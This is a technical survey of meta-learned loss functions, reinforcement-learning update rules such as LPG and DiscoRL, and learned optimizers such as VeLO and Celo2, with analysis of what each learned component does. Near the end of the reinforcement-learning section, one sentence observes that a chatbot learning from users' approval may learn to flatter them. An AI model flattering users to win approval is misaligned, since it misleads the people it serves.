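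With φ₀ and φ₁ both equal to 1, the formula is cross-entropy, apart from the tiny ε. If φ₁ is 1.1, the loss reaches zero where p is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a network that becomes more confident than that pays a penalty:

| Probability of the correct category | Cross-entropy | Learned loss with φ₁ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
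| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Below 0.91 the two columns differ by a constant, log 1.1, so the two losses have the same slope and train the network in the same way. Above 0.91 the slope of the learned loss changes sign, and training pushes the probability back down. The learned loss is therefore cross-entropy with a limit on confidence. This makes it not a proper loss, because when the true probability is 1, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.91.

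*Label smoothing*, an older method, has much the same effect. It takes a small fraction ψ, the smoothing strength, from the correct category's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all C categories, so a target of y becomes y(1 − ψ) + ψ/C. With ten categories and ψ = 0.1, the correct category gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Cross-entropy with these targets is lowest when the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.91, almost exactly where the learned loss has its minimum.

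The EvoMAL paper establishes the connection by comparing gradients at two points in training. At the start, when a network gives every category the same probability, the learned loss and cross-entropy push equally hard towards the correct one. When the network nears perfect accuracy on the training data, cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct category's probability up, while the learned loss with φ₁ above 1 pushes it down, as label smoothing does. The paper also plots AlexNet's internal features after training. With φ₁ = 1, the features look much like those from cross-entropy. With φ₁ = 1.1, they form tighter, better-separated clusters, as they do with label smoothing.

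The learned formula takes less computation than label smoothing because it needs a loss term only for the correct category, while label smoothing needs one for every category. For CIFAR-100, that is one term per image rather than a hundred. Raymond reports that patterns in the learned losses later inspired Sparse Label Smoothing Regularization, a hand-written loss that performs label smoothing much faster and with less memory. In this case, people could analyze what the outer loop found and rewrite it as a loss that anyone can use without meta-learning.

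### Other explanations of the gains

Two of the formulas that EvoMAL discovered are nearly the same. One takes the logarithm of √(y · p) and the other takes the logarithm of (y · p)². Since log √z is ½ log z and log z² is 2 log z, the second loss is four times as steep as the first before the search tunes their coefficients. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by four.

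The earlier learning-rate experiment showed that such steepness inflates the gain when the base rate is too low, and that some runs with the learned losses fail to converge when the rate is too high. Steepness can also mislead the search, because a steeper loss can score well in a 500-step trial even if it does little for a full training run. With an all-convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, EvoMAL scored much better than TaylorGLO during the search but only slightly better after full training. However, extending the trials from 500 to 10,000 steps did not improve the losses found for MNIST, which is some evidence that short trials are good enough, though only on an easy dataset.

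Another hypothesis is that learned losses help by leading training to flat regions, where small changes to the parameters matter less. Many researchers associate such regions with better performance on new data. Earlier work on TaylorGLO found that its learned losses led to flatter regions, and EvoMAL's losses did the same with the all-convolutional network. With AlexNet, EvoMAL's losses led to sharper regions than cross-entropy did, yet the error rate still fell by a percentage point, so flatness cannot be the whole explanation.

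A reader can see directly what some formulas do. Several losses for numerical prediction use the square root of the error, so a miss of 4 adds only twice as much to the loss as a miss of 1, compared with 16 times as much under squared error. Another treats every target above 1 as 1. Both reduce the influence of outliers, such as a faulty thermometer reading. Several classification losses resemble the focal loss, a hand-written function that gives easy examples less weight. The more complicated formulas usually performed worse than the simple ones.

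### A loss that changes at every step

EvoMAL fixes its loss formula before the base learner's training begins. Adaptive Loss Function Learning (AdaLFL), by Raymond and colleagues, instead keeps adjusting its loss network during that training, using the base learner's score on validation data. The researchers tested it on seven datasets, from crime statistics to CIFAR-100. They report gains, but the validation examples influence every training step, so they act partly as training data.

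A fixed loss gives the whole training run a single goal. For the five temperature readings from the earlier example (10, 11, 12, 13 and 34 degrees), that goal is the mean, 16, under squared error and the median, 12, under absolute error. If the loss changes from squared to absolute error during training, the final forecast depends on when it changes. Suppose the forecast has reached 16 when the loss changes, and each later step moves it by 0.1 times the slope of the average absolute error. The forecast then falls by 0.06 degrees per step until it reaches 13, and by 0.02 per step from there to 12. Training ends at 14.5 degrees if 25 steps remain after the change, at 13 if 50 remain, and at 12 if 100 remain. A forecast of 14.5 minimizes neither loss, so explaining that result requires knowing the whole sequence of losses and the learning rate.

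AdaLFL's loss network has 1,801 weights, so a run of 10,000 steps produces about 18 million weight values. Successive versions of the loss are similar, so a shorter summary may be possible, but it would describe only that run, because a different network or order of examples would produce a different sequence of losses. An analyst can study EvoMAL's formula once and apply the findings wherever someone uses it, but would have to study AdaLFL's losses again for each run.

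A loss that changes during training can still be easy to describe. Engineers often lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule that they can write in one line, and some of what AdaLFL learns may be equally simple. If the loss becomes less steep everywhere, the effect is a falling learning rate, and if it becomes completely flat, training stops. Raymond analyzes the adaptive losses as implicit learning-rate schedules and implicit early stopping. A change in the loss's shape is harder to summarize because it can move the minimum.

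### Work from 2026

Cross-entropy is still the usual loss for image classification, and *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026) calls it a reliable standard. Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, report larger gains over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 than EvoMAL's. Their learned loss raised accuracy from 87.6 to 91.1 percent with an 8-layer residual network, from 91.3 to 93.4 with 20 layers and from 92.5 to 93.9 with 32. In the same 20-layer comparison, label smoothing reached 91.5 percent, GLO 91.3 and TaylorGLO 91.6.

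For the main search, Meng and Pei used random forecasts with random labels instead of photographs, and required the loss network to give a higher loss to the worse forecast in each pair. In each of 80 generations, an evolutionary search kept the two best of six candidate networks and mutated them. Since the search trained no classifiers, the improvement at all three depths is some evidence that a learned loss can work across related architectures.

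It is less clear why this loss works. Cross-entropy already ranks every such pair correctly, so the ranking requirement alone is no reason to expect an improvement. The score also improves as the gap between the pair's two loss values grows, which favours steep losses. The learned loss and cross-entropy used the same learning-rate schedule, starting at 0.01, so some of the gain may again come from a larger effective step. When Meng and Pei trained the loss network on the same criterion by gradient descent instead of evolution, accuracy with 32 layers was 92.3 percent, slightly below cross-entropy. The criterion therefore allows both good and mediocre losses, and the search method affects which one is found. Plotting the learned loss would not settle the question either, because its network takes twenty inputs: the ten predicted probabilities and the ten label entries.

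Their comparison also includes an older method that, like AdaLFL, updates a loss network throughout training. It reached 93.4 percent with 20 layers, the same as Meng and Pei's fixed loss, and did slightly worse at the other two depths. On this dataset, at least, a changing loss had no advantage over the best fixed one.

Other groups now have language models write candidate losses as code. *EvoRank* (2026) applied this to ranking search results, and the losses it discovered did not transfer. The possible improvement from a better loss was smaller than the random variation in any test quick enough to run during the search for losses, and under those conditions a search mostly selects candidates that scored well by chance.

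Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, asked AI agents to write components for many kinds of learning system, including losses for language modelling. They tested each component on datasets the agent had not worked with. One agent's loss came close to the best results on both the familiar and the unfamiliar text datasets. It is a short program with three ingredients:

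- **A margin.** The loss subtracts 0.1 from the score of the correct next word and multiplies all scores by 10. The model has to favour the correct word by an extra margin before the loss becomes small.
- **Label smoothing** with a strength of 0.05, which discourages certainty.
- **An entropy penalty** with a weight of 0.01. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words, so this term encourages certainty.

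The margin comes from face recognition, where a system should separate different people as sharply as possible. Goldie and colleagues point out that such sharp separation is usually undesirable for language, because synonyms should get similar scores. The other two ingredients have opposing effects. It is easy to read this loss and see what each line does, but much harder to explain why the combination works.

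Goldie and colleagues picked out this example because it had transferred especially well. Across all tasks, the agents' components did worse on average than the standard ones. Even if we count only attempts that produced working code, the ratings imply that the standard components would beat the best agent's in about seven of ten comparisons on unfamiliar datasets. The agents used three open-weight models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

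A more cautious approach keeps the hand-written loss and learns only how much each part of it should count. *MetaOPD* (2026) does this for distillation, in which a student language model learns to imitate a teacher. A small network gives a weight to each token (a word or part of a word) in the student's own text, and meta-gradients train that network to lower the student's validation loss. For each token, the method yields a readable number that indicates whether a slightly higher weight would have helped. But one network sets all the weights, so adjusting it for one token also affects others, and a token may not receive a higher weight even when its number indicates that one would have helped.

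## Can a network replace the rules of reinforcement learning?

In supervised prediction, the data contain the correct answers, and a learned loss changes only how a model learns to match them. Reinforcement learning provides no correct answers. Instead, the *agent*, the program that acts, occasionally receives a reward, and its update rule has to turn those rewards into training targets. A learned rule therefore determines much more than a learned loss does in image classification. In 2020, the first rule to learn its own targets still scored below standard hand-written algorithms on Atari video games, the field's best-known benchmark, but by 2025 a successor had outscored every published hand-written algorithm.

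### Value functions and temporal-difference targets

Most hand-written algorithms train the agent to predict future reward. A *value function* estimates the total reward the agent will collect from each state onward, with later rewards discounted. Suppose a game leads from position A to position B and then ends with a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, B is worth 10 and A is worth 9.

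Temporal-difference (TD) learning finds these values gradually, by moving each estimate toward a target. If the agent currently values A at 2 and B at 4, the target for A is the reward on the way to B plus the discounted estimate for B, or 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This target is too low, but it rises toward 9 as the estimate for B approaches 10. Using later predictions as targets for earlier ones is called *bootstrapping*, and it lets an agent learn from fragments of play before the final result is known. The algorithm then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

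Early learned rules kept these hand-designed parts. MetaGenRL, from Kirsch's group, used meta-gradients to learn an objective for the policy, but people still defined the value function. According to *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), the learned objective could train new agents in entirely different environments, whereas RL² overfit. All of these environments were simulated robots.

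### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed the value function. Its rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), was the first to learn both what an agent should predict and how to learn from the prediction.

Besides its policy π, an LPG agent outputs a vector y of 30 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what y means. The update rule is a recurrent network that works backwards through a stretch of play, so its output for each step depends on what happened afterwards. For each step it takes in the reward, a flag that marks the end of the game, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

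Δθ ∝ E[π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y · ∇D(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action a if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second term, weighted by α_y, moves y towards ŷ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

Changing ŷ does not directly affect behaviour. It helps only if π̂ comes to depend on y over later updates, so the outer loop has to find a useful prediction and a use for it at the same time. This made meta-training unstable. Oh and colleagues stabilized it with penalties on large targets and overconfident predictions, and with a procedure that chose a suitable learning rate for each environment. Removing any of these hurt performance. In a new environment, a person still has to choose the learning rate and α_y.

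Meta-training used 15 small environments, mostly grid worlds in which the agent collects objects. On most of them LPG outperformed A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm with a value function. A variant that received an ordinary TD value function and learned only π̂ did much worse than LPG, so the learned prediction accounted for much of the gain.

The agent updated its parameters every 20 steps, while a game could last 2,000 steps. Information about rewards beyond the current 20 steps could reach the rule only through y, so a rule that used some form of bootstrapping would have a strong advantage in the outer loop. To see what y represented, the researchers held a policy fixed in a grid world and let LPG update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y grew large near rewarding squares, and the increase spread to neighbouring squares, much as values do in TD learning.

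They then trained a small network to recover the true values from y. At 0.995, the discount factor used to produce y, the network was almost as accurate as TD learning. It also recovered the values for lower discount factors, down to 0.9, which a single TD value could not provide. Therefore, y contained roughly the same information as several value functions with different horizons.

TD learning with a table of states provably converges to the true values. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions, y, could cycle or diverge. In 128 grid worlds, however, y ended up almost the same from two random starting points.

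One NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of the paper doubted that LPG had discovered anything new. The rule's inputs are a reward, an end-of-game flag, a discount factor and two successive predictions, which are the ingredients of a TD target. The reviewer argued that these inputs implicitly force y to be roughly a value function. The grid-world results fit that objection. They also mean that people can understand y fairly well, because it resembles a value function, which people had already invented.

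### Why LPG transferred only partly

LPG doesn't take the observation or the identity of the action as input, so the same rule works for a grid world and a video game. Agents trained with it exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, although LPG was meta-trained only on the toy environments. LPG beat A2C on a few games but did worse overall.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how the choice of meta-training tasks affects this transfer. Using more grid worlds helped, but their design also mattered. A rule meta-trained on five handmade grid worlds, designed to include delayed and random rewards, did better on simplified Atari games than one meta-trained on 64 random grid worlds.

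Their method, GROOVE, looks for such informative tasks automatically. It trains one agent with LPG's learned rule and another with A2C on the same grid world, and returns more often to the worlds where the A2C agent outperforms the LPG agent by the most. Using the gap to a perfect policy instead worked less well. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this measure favours artificially hard worlds, since it ignores how long a policy takes to learn.

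GROOVE scored higher than plain LPG on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, with one tie. Both remained below the best hand-designed algorithms. Training on better grid worlds narrowed the gap, but the experiments could not show how much more a rule might improve if it were trained directly on complex games.

### How DiscoRL sets its targets

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, ran that experiment and published the result in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, learns its rule from the Atari games themselves and uses agents with five outputs:

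- **π(s)**, the policy.
- **y(s)**, a vector with no assigned meaning that depends on the state.
- **z(s, a)**, a vector with no assigned meaning that depends on the state and on a possible action.
- **q(s, a)**, the estimated value of taking action a in state s.
- **p(s, a)**, a prediction of the agent's own policy one step later.

People defined q and p, and hand-written formulas set their targets. A learned component, the *meta-network*, sets the targets for the other three. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the end-of-game flags from a short segment of play, processes them backwards, and outputs the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. A second recurrent part carries information from one update to the next throughout the agent's training. The agent then minimizes

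L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

where L_aux contains the corresponding terms for q and p. The formula is short, hand-written and easy to read. It shows that the policy moves towards π̂, but the reason why π̂ has one value rather than another lies in the weights of the meta-network.

Bechtle and colleagues' network, by contrast, output a single loss value. Oh and colleagues argue that outputting targets is strictly more expressive. In the two-position game, for example, one could train both estimates, a = 2 for A and b = 4 for B, with the scalar loss (0.9b − a)². Its slope is −3.2 with respect to a and 2.88 with respect to b, so gradient descent would raise a, as it should, but would also lower b, away from its true value of 10.

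TD learning avoids this by treating 3.6 as a fixed number. The estimate for B then affects the update for A, but the estimate for A doesn't affect the update for B. Plain gradient descent on a scalar loss in a and b can't produce this one-way influence, because if both updates are slopes of one smooth function, b must affect the slope for a exactly as much as a affects the slope for b. Programmers can get around this by telling the software to treat certain predictions as constants, but they then decide in advance where the rule may bootstrap. With a network that outputs targets, the outer loop determines where to bootstrap, because the agent treats every target as a constant.

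### Compute and results

During discovery, a population of agents learns with the meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop computes meta-gradients through a window of their updates. The first rule, Disco57, came from 128 agents playing 57 Atari games on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips for 64 hours, about 170 times the core-hours used for the original version of LPG. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much play as three ordinary experiments on each game.

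New agents that learned with Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1 in each game. This figure is an *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The agents outscored MuZero, a hand-designed system that learns a model of the game and plans with it, and took less computing time.

The agents started from scratch, but the rule had been trained on the same 57 games, so results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence that it works well in general. The second rule, Disco103, was trained on 103 environments: the Atari games, 16 games with computer-generated levels (ProcGen) and 30 three-dimensional tasks (DMLab-30). Its training used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours.

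| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.86, above all published rules (known games) | About the same (known games) |
| ProcGen | Above all published methods | Higher (known games) |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Higher |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

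The additional environments left the Atari score almost unchanged but improved every other result in the table, including those on three games that were not used to discover either rule. Both rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used in discovery. When the researchers repeated discovery on grid worlds instead of Atari games, the resulting rule did much worse on Atari. Only the environments changed in that comparison, so the better architecture alone was not enough to overcome the limits of toy tasks.

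In another comparison, discovery worked far less well without the hand-defined value function q, so the existing concept of value was still essential to the best learned rule. The new predictions y and z added to it, since discovery also worked less well without them. The LPG results are compatible with this, because the LPG variant that did badly had a value function but no learned prediction.

### What the discovered predictions contain

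Oh and colleagues used Disco57 to study what the predictions y and z had come to represent. During play, the predictions often spiked shortly before a large reward or a change in the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices). The parts of the screen that affected the predictions most were often objects that would matter later in the game, and they differed from the parts that affected the policy or the value function.

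Spikes in a few selected games could be coincidence, so the researchers ran a probing test. They recorded agents at play and trained separate networks to forecast upcoming events from the discovered predictions, the policy or the value function. The networks forecast large rewards and future policy entropy better from the discovered predictions than from either of the other two. The outer loop had found signals about the near future that the researchers had not specified and that the policy and value function did not capture well.

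The researchers tested for bootstrapping more directly, by changing z at a later step in the meta-network's input and measuring the effect on the target ẑ for an earlier step. The target changed strongly, so the rule does build its targets from later predictions. When they removed this route by setting y and z to zero in the inputs that determine ŷ and ẑ, the agents learned substantially worse. Performance fell further when they also set y and z to zero for the policy target. The discovered predictions therefore affect how the policy changes, rather than only improving the agent's internal features as an auxiliary task would.

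A probe can show that y and z contain information about coming rewards, but not that the meta-network uses that information rather than something else in the same vectors. Zeroing the vectors shows that the meta-network uses something in them, but exaggerates the effect if the network responds badly to inputs it never received during discovery. In the released implementation, each vector has 600 entries, and the tests treat the vectors as blocks, so they don't show what any single entry means.

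The perturbation test shows that ẑ depends on later values of z, but not how. In TD learning, raising the estimate for B by 1 raises the target for A by 0.9, whatever the state. In DiscoRL, the size and even the direction of the effect can vary between segments of play. Knowing that the rule bootstraps is useful, but calculating the next target still requires running the network.

### Tests by other researchers in 2026

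DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, but the published analysis had focused mainly on Disco57. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines Disco103, concentrating on its long-term memory, the recurrent state that persists from update to update. Learned Policy Optimisation has no such memory, which is one reason researchers found it easier to summarize as a formula.

In the main test, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant in Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. With the memory intact, agents learned well for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

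Luo copied the memory from an agent that had learned with rewards at one scale into a new agent learning at another. Scores ran from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. With tiny rewards, an agent given a memory formed with very large rewards scored 0.53 if the memory could change during training, but only 0.02 if Luo restored the copied values after each update. Agents given a memory from the same reward scale scored about 0.9 either way. The memory apparently holds something about the size of the rewards, and the rule can revise it. These interventions show how the memory affects learning more clearly than a probe could, though Luo did not translate the memory's contents into a formula.

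The same study shows how easy it is to credit a learned rule with a gain that comes from elsewhere. When Luo swapped the effects of the actions midway through Catch, Disco103 agents recovered much better than agents trained with DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015 that learns action values from TD targets. But DQN was storing about 100,000 past steps, most of them from before the swap. When Luo cut its storage to match Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better.

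Disco103 also failed in one setting, the full Atari version of Pong. In all 30 runs, agents stayed close to the lowest possible score, and after a million steps the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros on a set of test images. Luo attributes this to the particular configuration and does not treat it as refuting the original results. The failure does show that the rule works only if the surrounding system is set up correctly, and that the rule itself is little help in finding what went wrong.

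*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale. The games were randomly generated neural networks, and the meta-network began with random weights. The run used 225 million steps of play, less than a hundredth of what Disco57 needed. Gaspard then trained new agents for 4 million steps on six familiar tasks. These agents had small networks and received compact descriptions of the game state instead of images. The table shows the average scores; higher is better.

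| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The discovery procedure evidently works outside DeepMind, since the new rule beat the untrained one on every task. It did not produce a competitive algorithm, and one can't tell from a single run whether more meta-training would. The new rule's results also varied. On Space Invaders, three of five agents came close to DQN, while the other two did worse than agents trained with the untrained rule.

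More surprisingly, the Disco103 column shows that the rule that set a record on Atari lost to a 2015 algorithm on four of six tasks, including two Atari games. This does not contradict the published scores, because DeepMind's agents learned from images, had much larger networks and trained for far longer. A learned rule can be excellent under some conditions and mediocre under others, and without a readable formula it is hard to predict which conditions will suit it.

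One such change of conditions is the presence of other learners in the environment. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning, and compared them with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and blocked each other's way less often.

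In a short navigation task, however, the return of a Disco103 team rose by 1.07 during training because the Disco103 agent's partner improved. The agent itself got worse. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on this task.

Luo and Li also report that the discovered predictions drifted towards maximum entropy, so they carried little information. The entropy they give, 8.485 nats, exceeds the maximum of about 6.4 for 600 categories, so it must combine several outputs or contain an error. Even so, they found that the predictions helped keep the policy from collapsing onto a few actions. If that is right, y and z serve a different purpose among learning partners than in Atari, and an explanation that holds in one setting may not hold in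 another.

They attribute some of the weaknesses to Disco103 not accounting for how its own updates will change what a partner learns. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) presents DUOS, a learned rule designed to account for this. DUOS plays repeated games with a table of payoffs, and its inputs are that table and the agent's own experience. After each match, the system applies the rule a second time with the names of the two actions swapped and averages the outputs, so the update cannot depend on what the actions are called. This guarantee is small, but it holds for any weights and does not require interpreting the network.

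### What people still design

The outer loop can only find rules that its designers' choices allow. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's commentary on DiscoRL, lists the parts still designed by hand: the agent's architecture, the auxiliary outputs, the form of the loss and the meta-training procedure. It also notes that nearly all the evidence comes from games with a fixed set of actions, rather than from robots or other systems with continuous control.

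These choices explain a large part of DiscoRL's success. They allow predictions that nobody had thought of, yet keep the space of rules smooth enough for gradients to search. They also exclude any approach to reinforcement learning that cannot be expressed as targets for these outputs. A person would have to think of such an approach and widen the space before the search could reach it.

Within that space, meta-gradients improve the current rule in small steps. They are unlikely to reach an unrelated idea that starts out worse and becomes useful only after much refinement. It is therefore doubtful that the method could keep producing new concepts as a community of researchers does. Evolutionary search and language models that write code, both among the approaches that Goldie and colleagues compare, can make larger jumps. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large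 Language Models* (2026) combines the two, and each candidate is an executable training procedure built around a loss function. People still set the limits of this search, since the agent's architecture, the optimizer and the training loop stay fixed.

DiscoRL also takes the reward as given. That is reasonable in Atari, where the goal is a high score. Most practical tasks have no such score, and writing a reward that captures what people want is an unsolved problem. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them, and a more efficient update rule would not correct that.

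## What do learned optimizers gain, and what has been found inside them?

When a network replaces the optimizer instead of the loss, people can still read the goal of training in the loss, although two optimizers can reach different parameters from the same loss. In 2020, researchers at Google analyzed four small learned optimizers and found mostly familiar techniques. The learned optimizers that now compete with the best hand-written ones have a different design, and no one appears to have analyzed them as fully.

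### Optimizers as state, transition and readout

Plain gradient descent has no memory, so each step depends only on the current gradient. Most other optimizers keep some record of earlier gradients. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, write such an optimizer as a *state* h, a *transition* F that updates the state from the current gradient g, and a *readout* that turns the new state into a change in the parameter x:

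h_new = F(h, g)

x_new = x + readout(h_new)

The standard optimizers fit this form if the readout may also use the current gradient:

| Optimizer | State | Transition | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None | None | −αg |
| Momentum | Velocity v | v ← βv + g | −αv |
| RMSProp | Average squared gradient s | s ← γs + (1 − γ)g² | −αg/√s |
| Adam | Average gradient m and average squared gradient s | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g² | −αm/√s |

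A person chooses the learning rate α and the decay rates β and γ. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

Momentum speeds up progress when gradients keep pointing the same way. With β = 0.9 and a constant gradient of 4, the velocity goes from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84 and approaches 40. If the gradient then drops to zero, the parameter keeps moving while the velocity shrinks by 10 percent per step. RMSProp and Adam compensate for the size of the gradients. Under a constant gradient of 4, Adam's averages of the gradient and its square settle at 4 and 16, so the step is α × 4/√16, or α. A constant gradient of 0.004 gives the same step.

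A learned optimizer replaces F with a network, and its state becomes a long list of numbers with no assigned meaning. The same network usually updates every parameter of the base learner and keeps a separate state for each, so in principle it can train models of any size.

### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

The largest attempt to learn a general-purpose optimizer was Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips. The optimizer has two levels. For each weight matrix of the base learner, a recurrent network with 512 units receives summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the planned run that has passed. It outputs the weights of a second network, with four units per layer, which computes the change to each parameter. The recurrent networks for different matrices also share a signal.

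VeLO's meta-training tasks ranged from image classifiers to language models, and the outer loop used evolution strategies on complete training runs. With no tuning by the user, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than sixteen times as fast on 14 percent. But the test tasks resembled the meta-training tasks and used small models, each trainable on one chip in under an hour.

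The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run, so it didn't reward steady progress along the way. Metz and colleagues report that the loss can stall or rise partway through a run. Someone watching the loss curve can't easily tell this from a failure.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark and found much less of an advantage. The results depended on the planned number of steps, which the user has to enter. On an advertising dataset, VeLO missed the training target when this number matched the full time budget but reached it when the number matched 75 percent of the budget. The reverse happened on a dataset of molecules. VeLO also didn't consistently reach a lower loss than standard optimizers with default settings. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, its training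 loss was 0.105 against Adam's 0.047, though its validation loss was the lowest of the optimizers tested.

Large language models were a bigger problem for VeLO. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that meta-training VeLO took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3, yet the optimizer failed on models with more than 600 million parameters.

### What Celo2 returns to hand design

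An earlier optimizer from the same group, Celo, reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. It learned the schedule of step sizes together with the update rule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame the learned schedule for its failure on large models. Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours, on four tasks in which a small network classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels. For each weight matrix, one step works as follows:

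1. Update three running averages of the gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of the squared gradient, with a rate of 0.95. Also update averages of the squared gradient for each row and column.
2. Scale all inputs to a standard size across the matrix.
3. For each parameter, feed its inputs into a network with two hidden layers of eight units, which outputs one number.
4. Orthogonalize the resulting matrix of numbers.
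5. Divide it by its root mean square, so that a typical entry is about 1.
6. Multiply it by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters, along with an optional weight-decay term that shrinks them slightly.

Only the third step is learned. The user sets the learning rate and its schedule. For some parameters, such as the embeddings that represent words, Celo2 uses AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

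Orthogonalization comes from Muon, a hand-written optimizer from 2024. An update matrix is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, and its *singular values* measure these strengths. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but makes the strengths roughly equal, so that rare directions in the gradients count as much as common ones. Computing this exactly would be slow. Muon and Celo2 instead use a few matrix multiplications that replace each singular value s with

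3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

and repeat this five times. Singular values of 1 and 0.1, a tenfold difference, end up at about 0.70 and 0.71.

After these steps, the network mainly determines the directions of the update. Step 4 removes most of the network's influence on how strong each direction is, and step 5 removes all of its influence on the update's overall size. VeLO's networks also determined the size of each update and how it changed during training.

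To test the design, Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters using Celo2-base, a simpler version without orthogonalization or AdamW:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| Outputs not divided by their root mean square | 3.961 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 units per layer | 3.869 |
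| No random rescaling of the base learner in meta-training | 4.417 |

Giving the network control of the magnitude made the optimizer worse, and so did making the network larger. The most important change was to the meta-training tasks, where the outer loop multiplied the base learner's starting parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that a rule that worked only at one scale scored badly. Adding orthogonalization and AdamW lowered the loss further on a larger model. Both helped without new meta-training, but they helped more when meta-training included them.

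### Comparisons with AdamW and Muon

In tests by Moudgil and colleagues, Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW on language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model had about a million times as many parameters as the models in meta-training. Celo2 also beat AdamW and VeLO at training an image classifier on ImageNet, in a run 25 times longer than any in meta-training. On three Atari games it roughly matched AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

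Users still have to search for Celo2's learning rate at each model size, because the best value fell from 0.00046 for the smallest language model to 0.00002 for the largest. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and orthogonalization raised the running time by about 30 percent.

The comparison with Muon is the most informative. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of its learned network instead of the momentum, so any difference in results measures what the learned part adds. On the model with 124 million parameters, this version had the lower loss for most of the run, but the two finished almost level, at 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon. With that gap, Celo2's model gave the correct next token about 0.05 percent more probability on average. The default version of Celo2, which scales its updates differently, finished slightly behind Muon at 3.36785.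 Most of Celo2's final performance at this size therefore comes from parts that people designed.

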